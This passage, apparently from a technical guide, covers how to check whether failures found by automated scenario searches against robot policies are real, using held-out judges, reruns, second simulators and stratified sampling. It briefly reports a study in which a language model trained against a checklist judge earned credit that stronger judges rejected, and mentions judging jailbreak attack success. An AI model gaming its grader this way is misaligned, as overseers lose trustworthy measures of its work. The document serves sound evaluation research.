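Some outcomes remain hard to judge from any picture. Cropping raised Gemini's score on contact-rich assembly only from 0.57 to 0.59. A simulator can output contact forces directly. Four of *FailBench*'s sources also include force or sound recordings, but its tests did not use them.

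### Keeping one judge out of the search

The search judge's own score will rise whether the search is finding real failures or false alarms. To tell the difference while the search is running, the tester can have a second judge, or a panel, score the same runs without letting its scores influence the search. Wan and colleagues propose a ratio for policy training that compares how much the two scores rise:

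$$\text{share of gain confirmed} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

Here Δ<sub>proxy</sub> is the rise in the training judge's average score between the first and last versions of the policy, and Δ<sub>panel</sub> is the rise in the held-out panel's score. A scenario search can compare its first random batch with its latest top scenarios instead. Suppose the search judge's average failure score rises from 0.14 to 0.84, and the held-out judge's rises from 0.15 to 0.36. The ratio is 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30, so the held-out judge confirms 30% of the gain. A negative ratio means the held-out judge's failure score fell while the search judge's rose.

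Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both differences, because the ratio becomes unstable when the search judge's gain is small. The two judges also need comparable scales. A judge that rarely scores above 0.5 will produce a low ratio even if it ranks every scenario correctly.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap in a language model that learned to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, GPT-4o-mini marked each answer against a checklist, and three stronger models marked the same answers without affecting the training. On medical questions, among the checklist items for which GPT-4o-mini had just started giving credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem but did not remove it, as the share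 stayed between 15% and 21%.

A failure search can track the share of newly flagged scenarios that the held-out judge marks as successes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar routine for language models, in which a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the answers every 20 training steps. If the share rises from round to round, the tester has a reason to stop and watch the videos.

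When the two judges disagree, either one may be wrong. A lenient held-out judge may miss failures that the search correctly found. A high ratio does not prove that the failures are real either, because the two judges may share an error, as the results from *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest. The held-out judge is more useful if it works from different evidence, such as another camera or the simulator state. It stops being independent if the tester keeps adjusting the search until the ratio looks good.

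Judges can also share mistakes that come from their instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong models preferred the trained model's answers when grading with the checklist, but the original model's answers when grading without it. If the search judge's prompt wrongly requires the cube to lie square to the tray, a held-out judge with the same prompt will confirm the false failures. The held-out judge should therefore receive only the instruction that the policy received.

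### Labelling the top scenarios

People can correct the judge while the search is running. After each round, someone checks the 20 or so highest-scoring runs, using extra camera views, and the tester updates the judge with the results. At a minute per run, checking ten rounds takes a little over three hours.

The simplest update is recalibration, which converts the judge's scores into more accurate probabilities. If only 30% of the runs that scored about 0.9 were real failures, 0.9 becomes 0.3. But the usual methods never reverse the order of two scores, so a search that ranks scenarios by score will pick the same ones as before. To change the ranking, the tester has to recalibrate separately for conditions such as a hidden tray or a dark scene, or retrain the judge on the labelled runs.

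Retraining the judge can work well. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for the drawer task on runs labelled by the simulator, including runs from policies already optimised against learned judges. Of the 256 runs the classifier scored highest, 254 were successes, compared with 100 for Robometer. When they trained new policies against the classifier, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave no clear further benefit, so a tester with a much better judge may have little reason to keep the old one.

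Even so, once one error is fixed, another can cause most of the findings. In the earlier search with a β of 0.1, 2% of scenarios were real failures with a score of 0.7, and 3% were hidden-tray false alarms with a score of 0.9. Suppose glare on the tray also produces false alarms in 0.5% of scenarios, with a score of 0.85. At first, glare accounts for only about 8% of the findings, because most are hidden-tray false alarms. If the tester then retrains the judge so that hidden-tray scenes score 0.1, like other harmless scenes, the share of findings that are real rises from 8% to 47%, but glare accounts for the other 53%.

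The first-round labels included few examples of glare, so they could do little to prevent this. Wan and colleagues describe the same problem with statistical error margins. A margin is valid only while new runs come from the same pool as the runs used to calculate it, and a search that responds to the corrected judge draws from a different pool. The tester therefore has to label new top scenarios after every update.

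Labelling the top-scoring scenarios targets the cases the search is about to report. Labelling scenarios on which several judges disagree would miss every error the judges share, and Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work on language reward models in which choosing examples by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. The labelled set should also include a few randomly chosen runs, to look for failures that the judge has missed.

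### Limiting and spreading the search

A weaker search puts less pressure on the judge, but it also finds fewer real failures. Afrin and Shihab give a limit on how much a panel will overrate the scenario it selects. If the panel's errors are zero on average and have light tails, the expected overestimate is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where *K* is the number of scenarios tried and *v* measures the spread of the panel's average error. With *v* equal to 1, the limit is 4.3 for 10,000 scenarios and 3.3 for 200. A tester who gives up 98% of the search therefore lowers the limit by only about a quarter. A short search gives better protection against a rare but very large error. If 0.1% of scenarios contain one, 200 random tries will find it only 18% of the time, while 10,000 will almost certainly do so.

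Stopping early does not guarantee a better mix of findings. In Luo and colleagues' second drawer study, success had risen by only 1.1 points a quarter of the way through training, but wrong-drawer failures had already risen by 0.7. Gentler optimisation slowed both increases.

Another option is to require different kinds of findings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, varied 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the light and some colours. They described each scene by the policy's internal activations at the start of the run, reduced these to two numbers, and divided the resulting plane into a grid of 10,000 cells. The search tries to maximise the sum of each cell's highest failure rate, so a second scene in the same cell adds nothing unless its failure rate is higher.

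Requiring diverse results prevents one false alarm from filling the list with near-copies. But it also rewards the search for finding a high score in every cell, including cells where the policy never fails and only a judge error can produce one. Suppose the policy can fail in 10 of 100 cells, and the judge raises false alarms in 30 others. A search without a diversity requirement might return 40 versions of one hidden-tray scene, all of them false alarms. A diverse search could return one scene from each of the 40 cells, including 10 real failures, but the tester may have to investigate 30 different false alarms. If the plain search had instead returned 40 versions of a real failure, requiring diversity would have lowered precision from 100% to 25%.

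A grid based on the policy's activations can count the same judge error as many different findings, because a blind spot in the judge's own camera does not affect those activations. The tester should also group findings by lighting and by what the judge's camera can see. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Similarly, a scenario search could keep several scenes per cell, though this helps only if the judge's errors vary within a cell.

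Zhao and colleagues judged outcomes with the benchmark's success check rather than a learned judge, but two of their rules could help with spurious findings. One repairs invalid scenes and deducts points from the search according to the size of the repair. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two far apart, an optimiser makes the smallest change that brings them close together again.

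Their other rule runs the policy four times in each scene and gives a score of zero if every run fails, because they wanted scenes the policy could sometimes complete. With a learned judge, this rule would remove scenes where the judge reports a failure every time, such as those with a permanently hidden tray. But it would also remove the worst real failures. If the policy truly fails 90% of the time in a scene, it has a 66% chance of failing all four runs. A tester could set such scenes aside for a human check instead of discarding them.

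### Matching the choice to the error

| Choice | Error it reduces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Re-render the run for the judge | False alarms from darkness and blocked views | Errors tied to object position, blind spots of the fixed camera |
| Veto by state predicate | False alarms about anything the rule measures | A narrow rule discards real failures |
| Combine several judges | Errors particular to one judge | Shared errors, and real failures that only one judge notices |
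| Crop the video or add a close-up | Errors about small or distant objects | Events outside the picture, outcomes that depend on contact |
| Keep a judge out of the search | Unnoticed growth in false alarms | Errors that both judges share |
| Label top scenarios and retrain | Known kinds of false alarm | New kinds that rise to the top in the next round |
| Shorten the search | Rare, very large errors | Fewer real failures found, common errors remain |
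| Require diverse findings | Many copies of one false alarm | More kinds of false alarm |
| Repair invalid scenes | Failures in scenes that break the task's rules | Judge errors in valid scenes |

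## Deciding whether a reported failure is real

When the search ends, the tester has to decide which of its findings show a fault in the policy. Accepting a false alarm sends engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and dismissing a real failure leaves a fault unfixed. A tester who knows that the judge is unreliable may dismiss too many findings.

No one seems to have measured how often robot failure searches wrongly dismiss real failures, but software testing has a similar problem. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of a program, so developers try to predict which tests are flaky and ignore their failures. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) applied such predictors to 10,000 builds of the Chromium web browser. Their precision was 99.2%, yet they would have dismissed 76.2%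 of the failures caused by real faults. The precision could be that high only because flaky failures far outnumbered real ones.

Some of those dismissals came from tests that the predictors had correctly labelled as flaky. Tests that were flaky at other times caught more than a third of the real faults. Predictors that assessed each failure, instead of each test, wrongly dismissed 20.3%. A robot tester who dismissed every dark scene because most had produced false alarms would make the same mistake as the predictors that assessed whole tests.

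The checks below are roughly in order of cost, and the tester can stop once the verdict is clear.

### Checking the stored run

In simulation, the tester first checks the stored state, which records the cube's final position, whether the gripper released it and whether any objects overlapped. If the cube is at rest in the tray and the gripper is open, the judge was wrong about the placement. If the cube is on the floor, the judge was right about the outcome, but the cause could still be a physics error, an impossible scenario or a faulty success rule.

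Recording how far the run missed each requirement helps with this decision. For the cube, a miss of one millimetre is a reason to check the rule's threshold, while a miss of half a metre is not. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool that records the size of each miss, examined a bowl-stacking task from RoboDojo. The benchmark had given all six failures of one policy the same partial score, although the policy had failed in opposite ways in two of them.

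Next, the tester re-renders the run in bright light from an unobstructed camera and runs the judge again. If the state shows a success and the judge now reports one too, the poor view explains the false alarm. If the judge still reports a failure, it may have made another error, or its definition of the task may differ from the state predicate's. The tester then compares the outcome with the written instruction.

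### Repeating the scenario

Rerunning the scenario with new random seeds shows how often the policy fails in it. A failure confirmed by the simulator state is still real even if later runs succeed. A judge that can't see the tray may report a failure every time, so repeated failure verdicts don't prove that the failure is real. The tester should therefore score the reruns from the simulator state where possible.

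A failure that occurs in 30% of runs is absent from five repeats with probability

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in five repeats | Repeats needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

If five repeats produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The original run should not count towards the rate, because the search selected it for its high failure score.

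More repeats may not reproduce a failure if something about the original machine contributed to it. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 known flaky software tests on different hardware. Only 62 both passed and failed, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. A robot tester should therefore rerun the scenario with the original seed, software and hardware before changing the seed.

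The repeat runs also have to fail in the same way. If the arm drops the cube in one run and hits the obstacle in another, the tester has two findings to investigate.

### Changing one condition at a time

To find the cause, the tester takes the failing scenario and returns one condition at a time to its normal value. If the failures stop when the lamp is back to normal, they required darkness. Adding only darkness to a normal scene could miss this, because the policy might fail only when the scene is dark and the cube is also slippery.

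Each version of a test needs several runs, because the same test can pass in one run and fail in another. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites earlier work on driving simulators in which up to 74% of tests in some set-ups changed between pass and fail when repeated. The paper's method shortens a failing test by removing parts of it. By default, it runs each shortened version 30 times and keeps it only if statistical tests indicate that it fails in a similar way to the original, and about as often or more often.

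The experiments used a simulated lift-dispatching system and a simulated wheeled robot. The shortened tests reproduced the original failure more often than the full tests did. For the robot, the better version of the method had a median reproduction rate of 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third.

Their tests were sequences of passengers or positions along a route, so a tester would have to adapt the method to scene settings. The method also targets only the most common kind of failure in each test, so the tester should review rarer kinds separately. At Humeniuk and colleagues' 280 seconds per run, 30 runs for each of five conditions would take about 12 hours.

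A held-out judge is useful mainly when no state predicate covers the question, such as whether towels are neatly folded. Its agreement with the original judge is weak evidence that the failure is real, because both judges can make the same error. If the two disagree, human reviewers should check the finding.

### Running a second simulator

A second simulator can expose errors in the first one's physics or rendering. The main evidence comes from driving. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators (BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity). Their method, MultiSim, runs every proposed road in two simulators during the search and favours roads where the car does badly in both.

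They then reran a sample of the failures in the simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed all five reruns. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, and 47% for searching in a single simulator. The comparison slightly favours MultiSim, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in all five reruns in both of the other simulators.

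The best pair of simulators depended on the system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for one system and 98% for another, but only about 26% for the third. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for that third system. Using two simulators did not always find more valid failures than using one. For one of the systems, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, but also many more invalid ones.

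A serious objection is that a real fault may show up in only one simulator. One of the driving systems sometimes crossed into the left lane in BeamNG, on a short stretch of road before a left turn, but stayed in its lane in Donkey. Sorokin and colleagues did not establish why. The cause could be an error in BeamNG or a weakness in the driving system that Donkey's graphics or vehicle handling did not trigger.

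Requiring five failures out of five is also strict. A fault that causes failure in 80% of runs would meet this requirement only 33% of the time.

Requiring simulators to agree on a failure is most harmful when one of them leaves out the part of the world that causes it. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified driving simulators with slow, detailed ones. They agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but almost always because the car passed in both. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The researchers also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking task and 16% in a motorway task.

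The paper's agreement figures are not fully consistent, but however they are read, the fast simulators missed most of the failures that the detailed ones reported. For emergency braking, the fast simulator gave the driving system the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor data. A simulator that supplied the cube's true position in the same way could never reproduce a failure caused by darkness.

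Robot arms raise a similar problem with contact. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from one physics engine, PhysX, to another, Newton. The researchers simplified the contact shapes of the gripper and the handle, and standardised the lift after the grasp. Their test could therefore check the approach and the grasp, but not reliably whether the mug would slip during the lift.

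Even matching success rates can hide differences between individual runs. *SC3-Eval* (2026), which evaluates policies in generated video, sorts runs by whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it. It then checks whether each generated run has the same outcome as its real counterpart. A tester can compare two simulators in the same way. If the cube slips from the gripper in one and the arm hits the obstacle in the other, the second failure does not confirm the first.

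If the robot fails the same way in a simulator with different physics and rendering, a simulator error is unlikely. If it doesn't, the tester still has to find out which simulator is wrong.

### Asking people and using the robot

Human reviewers should receive the instruction, the clearest views of the run and the option to answer "cannot tell", but not the judge's verdict. The tester should mix in some runs that the judge passed, because reviewers who know that every run was flagged can guess the verdict.

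Some published reviews are not blind. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three people classified a mobile robot's failures using video, the planner's history and the simulator state. All three agreed on 13 of 15 manipulation failures, and they settled their disagreements together. But they were checking failure points that a model had suggested, so the suggestions may explain part of their agreement.

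People can notice when the judge's rule doesn't match the instruction or when an object moves in an impossible way, but their agreement is weak evidence if they saw only a blocked camera view.

The most expensive check is to recreate the scene with a real robot. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in simulation and on a Franka arm, with 30 runs in each of twelve matched combinations of policy and setting. Task success rates in simulation and on the real arm had a correlation of 0.91, but rates of safety violations had a correlation of only 0.09. The unsafe behaviour itself did appear in both. One policy, for example, opened a drawer only after knocking an object over.

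If the real arm fails in the same way as the simulated one, that is strong evidence of a fault in the policy. A few successful trials on the real arm do not rule out a fault, because the failure may be less frequent there than in simulation.

### Three findings worked to a verdict

Suppose the search returns three cube-and-tray scenarios with failure scores above 0.9. The results below are invented.

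In one reported failure, a shadow falls across the tray. The stored state shows the cube at rest inside the tray with the gripper open, and the judge changes its verdict to success when the tester re-renders the run in bright light, so the report is a false alarm. The shadow also reaches the policy's camera, so the tester runs the scenario 20 more times, and the stored state shows success each time. The policy could still fail in up to 14% of runs in this lighting, so the tester rejects the finding but does not list the scenario as safe.

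In another case, the lamp is nearly off. The simulator state shows the cube on the table, six centimetres from the tray, and the judge still reports a failure when the scene is re-rendered in bright light. The policy fails in 7 of 20 repeats with the lamp dimmed, and in none of 20 with the lamp at its normal brightness and everything else unchanged. If the lamp made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time. There are also no abnormal contacts, so this is a real failure caused by darkness, provided the robot is meant to work in light that dim. A trial on the real arm would show whether its camera works better in dim light than the simulated one.

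In the remaining scenario, the arm lowers the cube into the tray and lets go, and the cube sinks through the bottom. The state predicate, the judge, its clear-view verdict and the held-out judge all indicate a failure, which recurs in 12 of 20 repeats. But the stored state shows the cube overlapping the solid floor of the tray, which is physically impossible. When the tester replays the last half-second of each failed run with shorter physics steps, the cube comes to rest in the tray every time. The failure is therefore a simulator artefact, even though five checks had supported it.

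The replay is essential because successful runs can also contain abnormal contacts, as Zhou and colleagues found. The repair depends on the error. According to the PhysX documentation they cite, the engine pushes overlapping objects apart quickly. The documentation suggests limiting that speed, but a limit would not stop a cube from sinking.

| Evidence | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The state shows a success that fits the instruction, and the judge agrees in a clear view (the shadow) | False alarm | Add the run to the judge's tests |
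| The state shows a success that fits the instruction, but the judge reports a failure even in a clear view | False alarm | Look for another cause of the judge's error |
| The state shows a failure, the physics is normal and the scenario is permitted (the darkness) | Real failure | Report it with its failure rate and likely cause |
| The state shows a real failure, but no repeat fails | Real failure, frequency uncertain | Keep it, and run more repeats if the harm could be serious |
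| The failure disappears when the tester corrects the physics (the sinking cube) | Simulator artefact | Repair the simulator and run the scenario again |
| The robot did what the instruction says, but the predicate rejects the run | Faulty success rule | Repair the rule and rescore the other runs |
| No policy could succeed, or the scene is outside the robot's intended conditions | Invalid scenario | Correct the search ranges |
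| Two simulators disagree, and the tester can't tell which is wrong | Unresolved | Try the scene on the real robot |
| There is no simulator state, and reviewers cannot tell what happened | Unresolved | Repeat the scene with another camera |

If the tester doesn't have the resources for the next step, the finding stays unresolved. Counting it as a false alarm would make the policy look safer than the evidence supports, and counting it as a real failure would make it look less safe.

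### Rules that explain spurious failures

Invalid scenarios often follow a pattern, such as a cube that is too heavy for the arm. Jodat and colleagues developed a way to learn such patterns as if-then rules:

1. Run an initial set of random tests, and add more of whichever outcome, pass or fail, is rarer.
2. Train a quick model to predict the score of a new test, where a negative score means failure.
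3. Accept the prediction if it stays on the same side of zero after allowing for the model's average error. Otherwise, run the test and retrain the model.
4. Fit if-then rules to all the labelled tests.

If the average error is 2, for example, the method counts a predicted score of 8 as a pass without running the test. When the predicted score is −1, the actual score could be anything from −3 to 1, so the method runs the test.

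On 16 test problems, the rules correctly predicted whether a test would pass or fail 83% of the time on average. When the rules predicted a failure, they were right 72% of the time, and they identified 88% of all failures. Rules learned from random tests alone were right 57% of the time when they predicted a failure, and they identified 83% of all failures.

These figures measure how well the rules predict failures, not whether the failures are spurious. To check that, Jodat and colleagues took only the network router and aircraft autopilot rules whose matching tests had all failed. A network expert approved all seven router rules. One of them predicted poor call quality when three high-priority traffic types together exceeded 75% of their maximum. The expert said he could not have worked this out from his existing tests, and the source code confirmed the reason.

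For the autopilot, 47 of the 56 rules described spurious failures, according to the aircraft's handbook. The other nine may describe real faults, so a tester who dismissed every failure that matched a rule could have missed them.

A severe fault in the policy and an impossible task can both produce a rule that holds without exception, such as "if the cube weighs more than 4 kilograms, the run fails" or "if the light is below 5 lux, the run fails." The arm's rated load can show that the heavy cube is an unfair test, but whether the low light is unfair depends on where the robot will work.

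In that study, the labels came from measured system behaviour. If a judge supplies the labels, rules such as "if the obstacle stands between the camera and the tray, the run fails" may instead describe where the judge makes mistakes. Such a rule suggests which findings to review together, but it doesn't establish whether any one of them is real.

### Grouping findings and reusing false alarms

One cause can produce many findings. In ordinary software, *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests failed in clusters that shared a cause, averaging 13.5 tests per cluster. A failure search could produce larger clusters because it tries variations of its highest-scoring cases.

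A tester can start by grouping findings with similar scenario settings. During their search, Humeniuk and colleagues removed scenarios whose lists of settings were nearly identical. They also recorded which of five problems occurred in each failed run, such as a wrong estimate of a box's position or a robot that got stuck. For the cube, the tester can group findings by where the cube ended up, how much of the tray the judge's camera could see and how bright the picture was.

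Written explanations can also help. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorted descriptions of robot failures into named groups. Combined over several attempts, these groups covered every failure type that experts had defined. But an explanation can repeat the judge's mistake. "The cube is not in the tray" could describe both a dropped cube and a hidden one, so the tester should not group failures by explanation alone.

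Grouping findings saves work on the slow checks. Reading the simulator state takes almost no time, so the tester should do it for every finding. A physical robot has no simulator state. Suppose tests on one produce 40 findings in which an obstacle hides the tray, and the tester investigates five at random. If all five are false alarms, up to 17 of the 40 could still be real failures, at 95% confidence. The tester can identify the pattern from these five but can't justify dismissing the other 35. With a second camera, the tester could check all the new runs quickly.

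Each confirmed false alarm can become a test case for the judge. The tester saves the run's state, the original pictures, the instruction and the correct answer, which is "success", or "cannot tell" if the pictures are unreadable. The tester repeats the test whenever the judge's model, prompt or camera changes.

As in the audit, the tests also need real failures, ideally one to match each false alarm, such as a run with the same shadow but with the cube beside the tray. The tester should keep some cases from each group out of any retraining, to check whether the new judge has learned to handle shadows or only memorised the examples.

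## Correcting the failure count and reporting it

A search can flag hundreds of runs, often too many for people to check one by one, so the tester has to estimate how many are real failures. The judge's error rates from the audit may not apply to these runs, because the search has since changed which runs the judge receives.

### Why the audit's error rates stop applying

Suppose the audit used random scenarios, and the judge detected 80% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of successes. These rates will not hold once the search moves into darker scenes. Even a false-alarm rate measured separately on the audit's dark scenes will be too low, because those scenes were typical. The search keeps the dark scenes with the highest failure scores, and the judge mislabels an unusually large share of them.

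Some judges come with a statistical guarantee that has the same weakness. In conformal prediction, a developer runs the judge on held-out runs with known outcomes, records the size of each error and takes, for example, the 95th percentile as a margin. An interval of that margin around each later score then contains the true value 95% of the time. This holds for any judge and any data distribution, provided that the later runs come from the same pool as the held-out ones. Under this condition, called exchangeability, nobody could tell from the errors which set a run came from.

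A search breaks this condition because it picks runs by their scores. The guarantee can hold for the whole pool even if every scenario the search reports is among the 5% whose true values fall outside their intervals. Wan and colleagues describe the same loss of the guarantee when developers filter runs by a judge's own scores or train a policy against the judge. Online versions of the method keep recalibrating as new runs arrive, but their guarantee holds only over a long sequence of runs, and a search may end after a few hundred scenarios.

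### Estimating the real failures from a sample

The tester can instead measure the judge's precision on the search's own output. Suppose a search runs 1,000 scenarios and the judge flags 400 of them, 250 in dark or obstructed scenes and 150 in ordinary ones. Reviewers then check 50 randomly chosen flagged runs from each group.

| Group | Flagged | Checked | Real failures in the sample | Estimated real failures |
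|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or obstructed | 250 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 25 |
| Ordinary | 150 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 120 |
| Both | 400 | 100 | 45 | 145 |

About 145 of the 400 flags are real, or 36%. Pooling the two samples would give 45%, or 180 real failures. That is too high, because ordinary scenes make up half of the sample but only 37.5% of the flags. The stratified estimate avoids this by weighting each group by its size:

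$$\hat{T} = \sum_h N_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of flagged runs in group *h*, and *p̂*<sub>h</sub> is the share of checked runs in that group that were real failures. If reviewers checked *n*<sub>h</sub> runs in each group, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h-1}}$$

The standard error in the example is 11.9, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 122 to 168. A simple random sample of 100 flags would have given an interval about 40% wider. The approximation is rough for the dark group because reviewers found only five real failures there. An exact calculation for that group alone gives an interval of about 8 to 55.

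The tester should define the groups before the review, using information available for every run, such as the lamp's brightness or how much of the tray the judge's camera can see. The review sample must also be random. If people have already labelled the top-scoring runs to improve the judge, those runs can form a separate group with a known failure count, but they can't be used to estimate failures in the rest.

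Reviewers will not be able to decide every case. If they answered "cannot tell" for 10 of the 45 dark runs that the table counts as not real, the share of dark runs that are real failures is between 10% and 30%. The estimate of real failures among all 400 flags then ranges from 145 to 195, before allowing for sampling error.

None of this counts the failures that the judge missed, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the 600 unflagged runs. Suppose they check 100 and find five real failures. That suggests about 30 missed failures among the 600, with an exact interval of roughly 10 to 68, and brings the total to about 175 real failures in the 1,000 runs. If they had found none, the judge could still have missed up to 18.

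### What the Rogan–Gladen correction gets wrong here

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. If a share θ of runs are real failures, and the judge flags a share *d* of the failures and a share *f* of the successes, then the share of all runs that it flags is

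$$p = d\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving an equivalent equation for θ:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{d - f}$$

With the audit's rates, this gives (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.467, or about 467 real failures in the 1,000 runs. By this formula, about 373 of the 400 flagged runs are real failures, and the judge missed another 93. The reviewers' samples suggest that 145 of the flagged runs are real failures and that the judge missed 30.

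The error comes almost entirely from the false-alarm rate. Based on the samples, the judge detected 83% of the failures in the search, close to the audit's 80%, but raised false alarms on 31% of the successes, compared with 5% in the audit. Putting these rates into the formula necessarily gives 175 failures, because the rates come from the same counts.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that testers can reuse a judge's old error rates when the mix of cases changes, but only if its verdict depends solely on whether the answer is correct and not, for example, on which model wrote it. For a robot, the verdict would have to depend solely on whether the policy failed and not, for example, on a lamp in the scene.

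Because the formula divides by *d* − *f*, it also magnifies errors when the judge barely distinguishes failures from successes. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate by at most about 1.3 points when this difference is 0.75, but by up to 10 points when it is 0.1.

### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. The same correction works for the cube search, where 400 flags times 36% again gives about 145 failures. The precision has to come from the search being corrected. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add failures the judge missed.

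It needs more care when the search counts tasks instead of runs. Suppose a search covers 100 tasks and flags at least one scenario in 80 of them, with a precision of 25%. If it stopped at the first flag in each task, about 20 tasks contain a confirmed failure. If it collected four flags in each of the 80 tasks, and each had an independent 25% chance of being real, the chance of at least one real failure per task is

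$$1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$$

and about 55 tasks contain one. This is the reasoning behind the paper's advice to collect several flagged answers for each request. For Best-of-N, a single flagged answer gave very little confidence that the attack had worked.

Robot runs are often less independent than this, because the same obstacle may hide the tray in all four flagged scenarios. The tester should therefore collect flags from different scenes, and reviewers still have to check those flags.

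### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Reviewing simulated runs corrects the judge's errors but not the simulator's. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimates a policy's average performance on a real robot from many simulated runs and a few real ones. The tester draws scenes at random, simulates all of them and repeats a random subset on the robot. The average difference between the paired results then corrects the simulated average:

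$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} \text{sim}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{paired}} (\text{real}_i - \text{sim}_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of paired scenes and *N* is the number of scenes that the tester only simulates. For example, suppose a policy fails in 20% of 1,000 simulated scenes, and its failure rate in 50 paired scenes is 10 points higher on the robot than in simulation. The corrected failure rate is then 30%. The stratified estimate for the cube search works the same way, with the judge in place of the simulator and the reviewers in place of the robot.

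Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim reduced the width of the confidence interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.160. It needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing without simulation to reach the same precision, and over 20% fewer for a second policy, π0.

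The savings depend on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for π0. In another test of π0, with easier starting positions, it was about −0.05 and SureSim gave no advantage. Adding simulations also stops helping beyond a certain point, because the uncertainty in the paired differences remains.

SureSim's guarantee assumes that all the scenes are independent draws from one distribution. Even these experiments only approximated this, since the additional simulated objects came from a public library and not from the set on the table. A failure search violates the assumption much more. A 10-point correction from random scenes is of little use for nearly dark ones, where the simulated camera may be far better or worse than the real one. The tester would have to repeat a random sample of the search's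 own scenes on the robot and calculate a new correction. Wan and colleagues point out that retraining the policy also makes this necessary, while Badithela and colleagues evaluated only fixed policies.

### How false alarms reverse comparisons

Suppose a second search method also runs 1,000 scenarios, and the judge flags only 220 of them. Reviewers check a random sample of 100 flags and confirm 80, so about 176 of the 220 are real. Based on the reviewers' checks, the second method found about 31 more real failures than the first, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 58, even though the first method's 400 flags make it look nearly twice as good.

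That interval accounts only for chance in which flags the reviewers sampled. Each method might find more or fewer failures if the tester reran it with a new random seed, so a fair comparison needs several runs of both. It should also compare the number of distinct faults, since 176 failures could be slight variations of the robot dropping one cube.

Judge errors can reverse the ranking of two policies in the same way. In the next example, policy B fails less often than policy A, but it tends to place the cube near the tray's front wall, where the judge often can't see it. The judge detects 90% of each policy's failures.

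| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures in 1,000 runs | 120 | 80 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Runs that the judge flags | 117 | 164 |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate using A's error rates | 120 | 173 |

The judge's raw counts make the worse policy look better, and the correction widens the gap from 47 to 53 because it counts B's additional false alarms as failures.

Fiedler measured a similar reversal between two language models. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of the biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its verdicts on Gemma's answers were not clearly better than chance.

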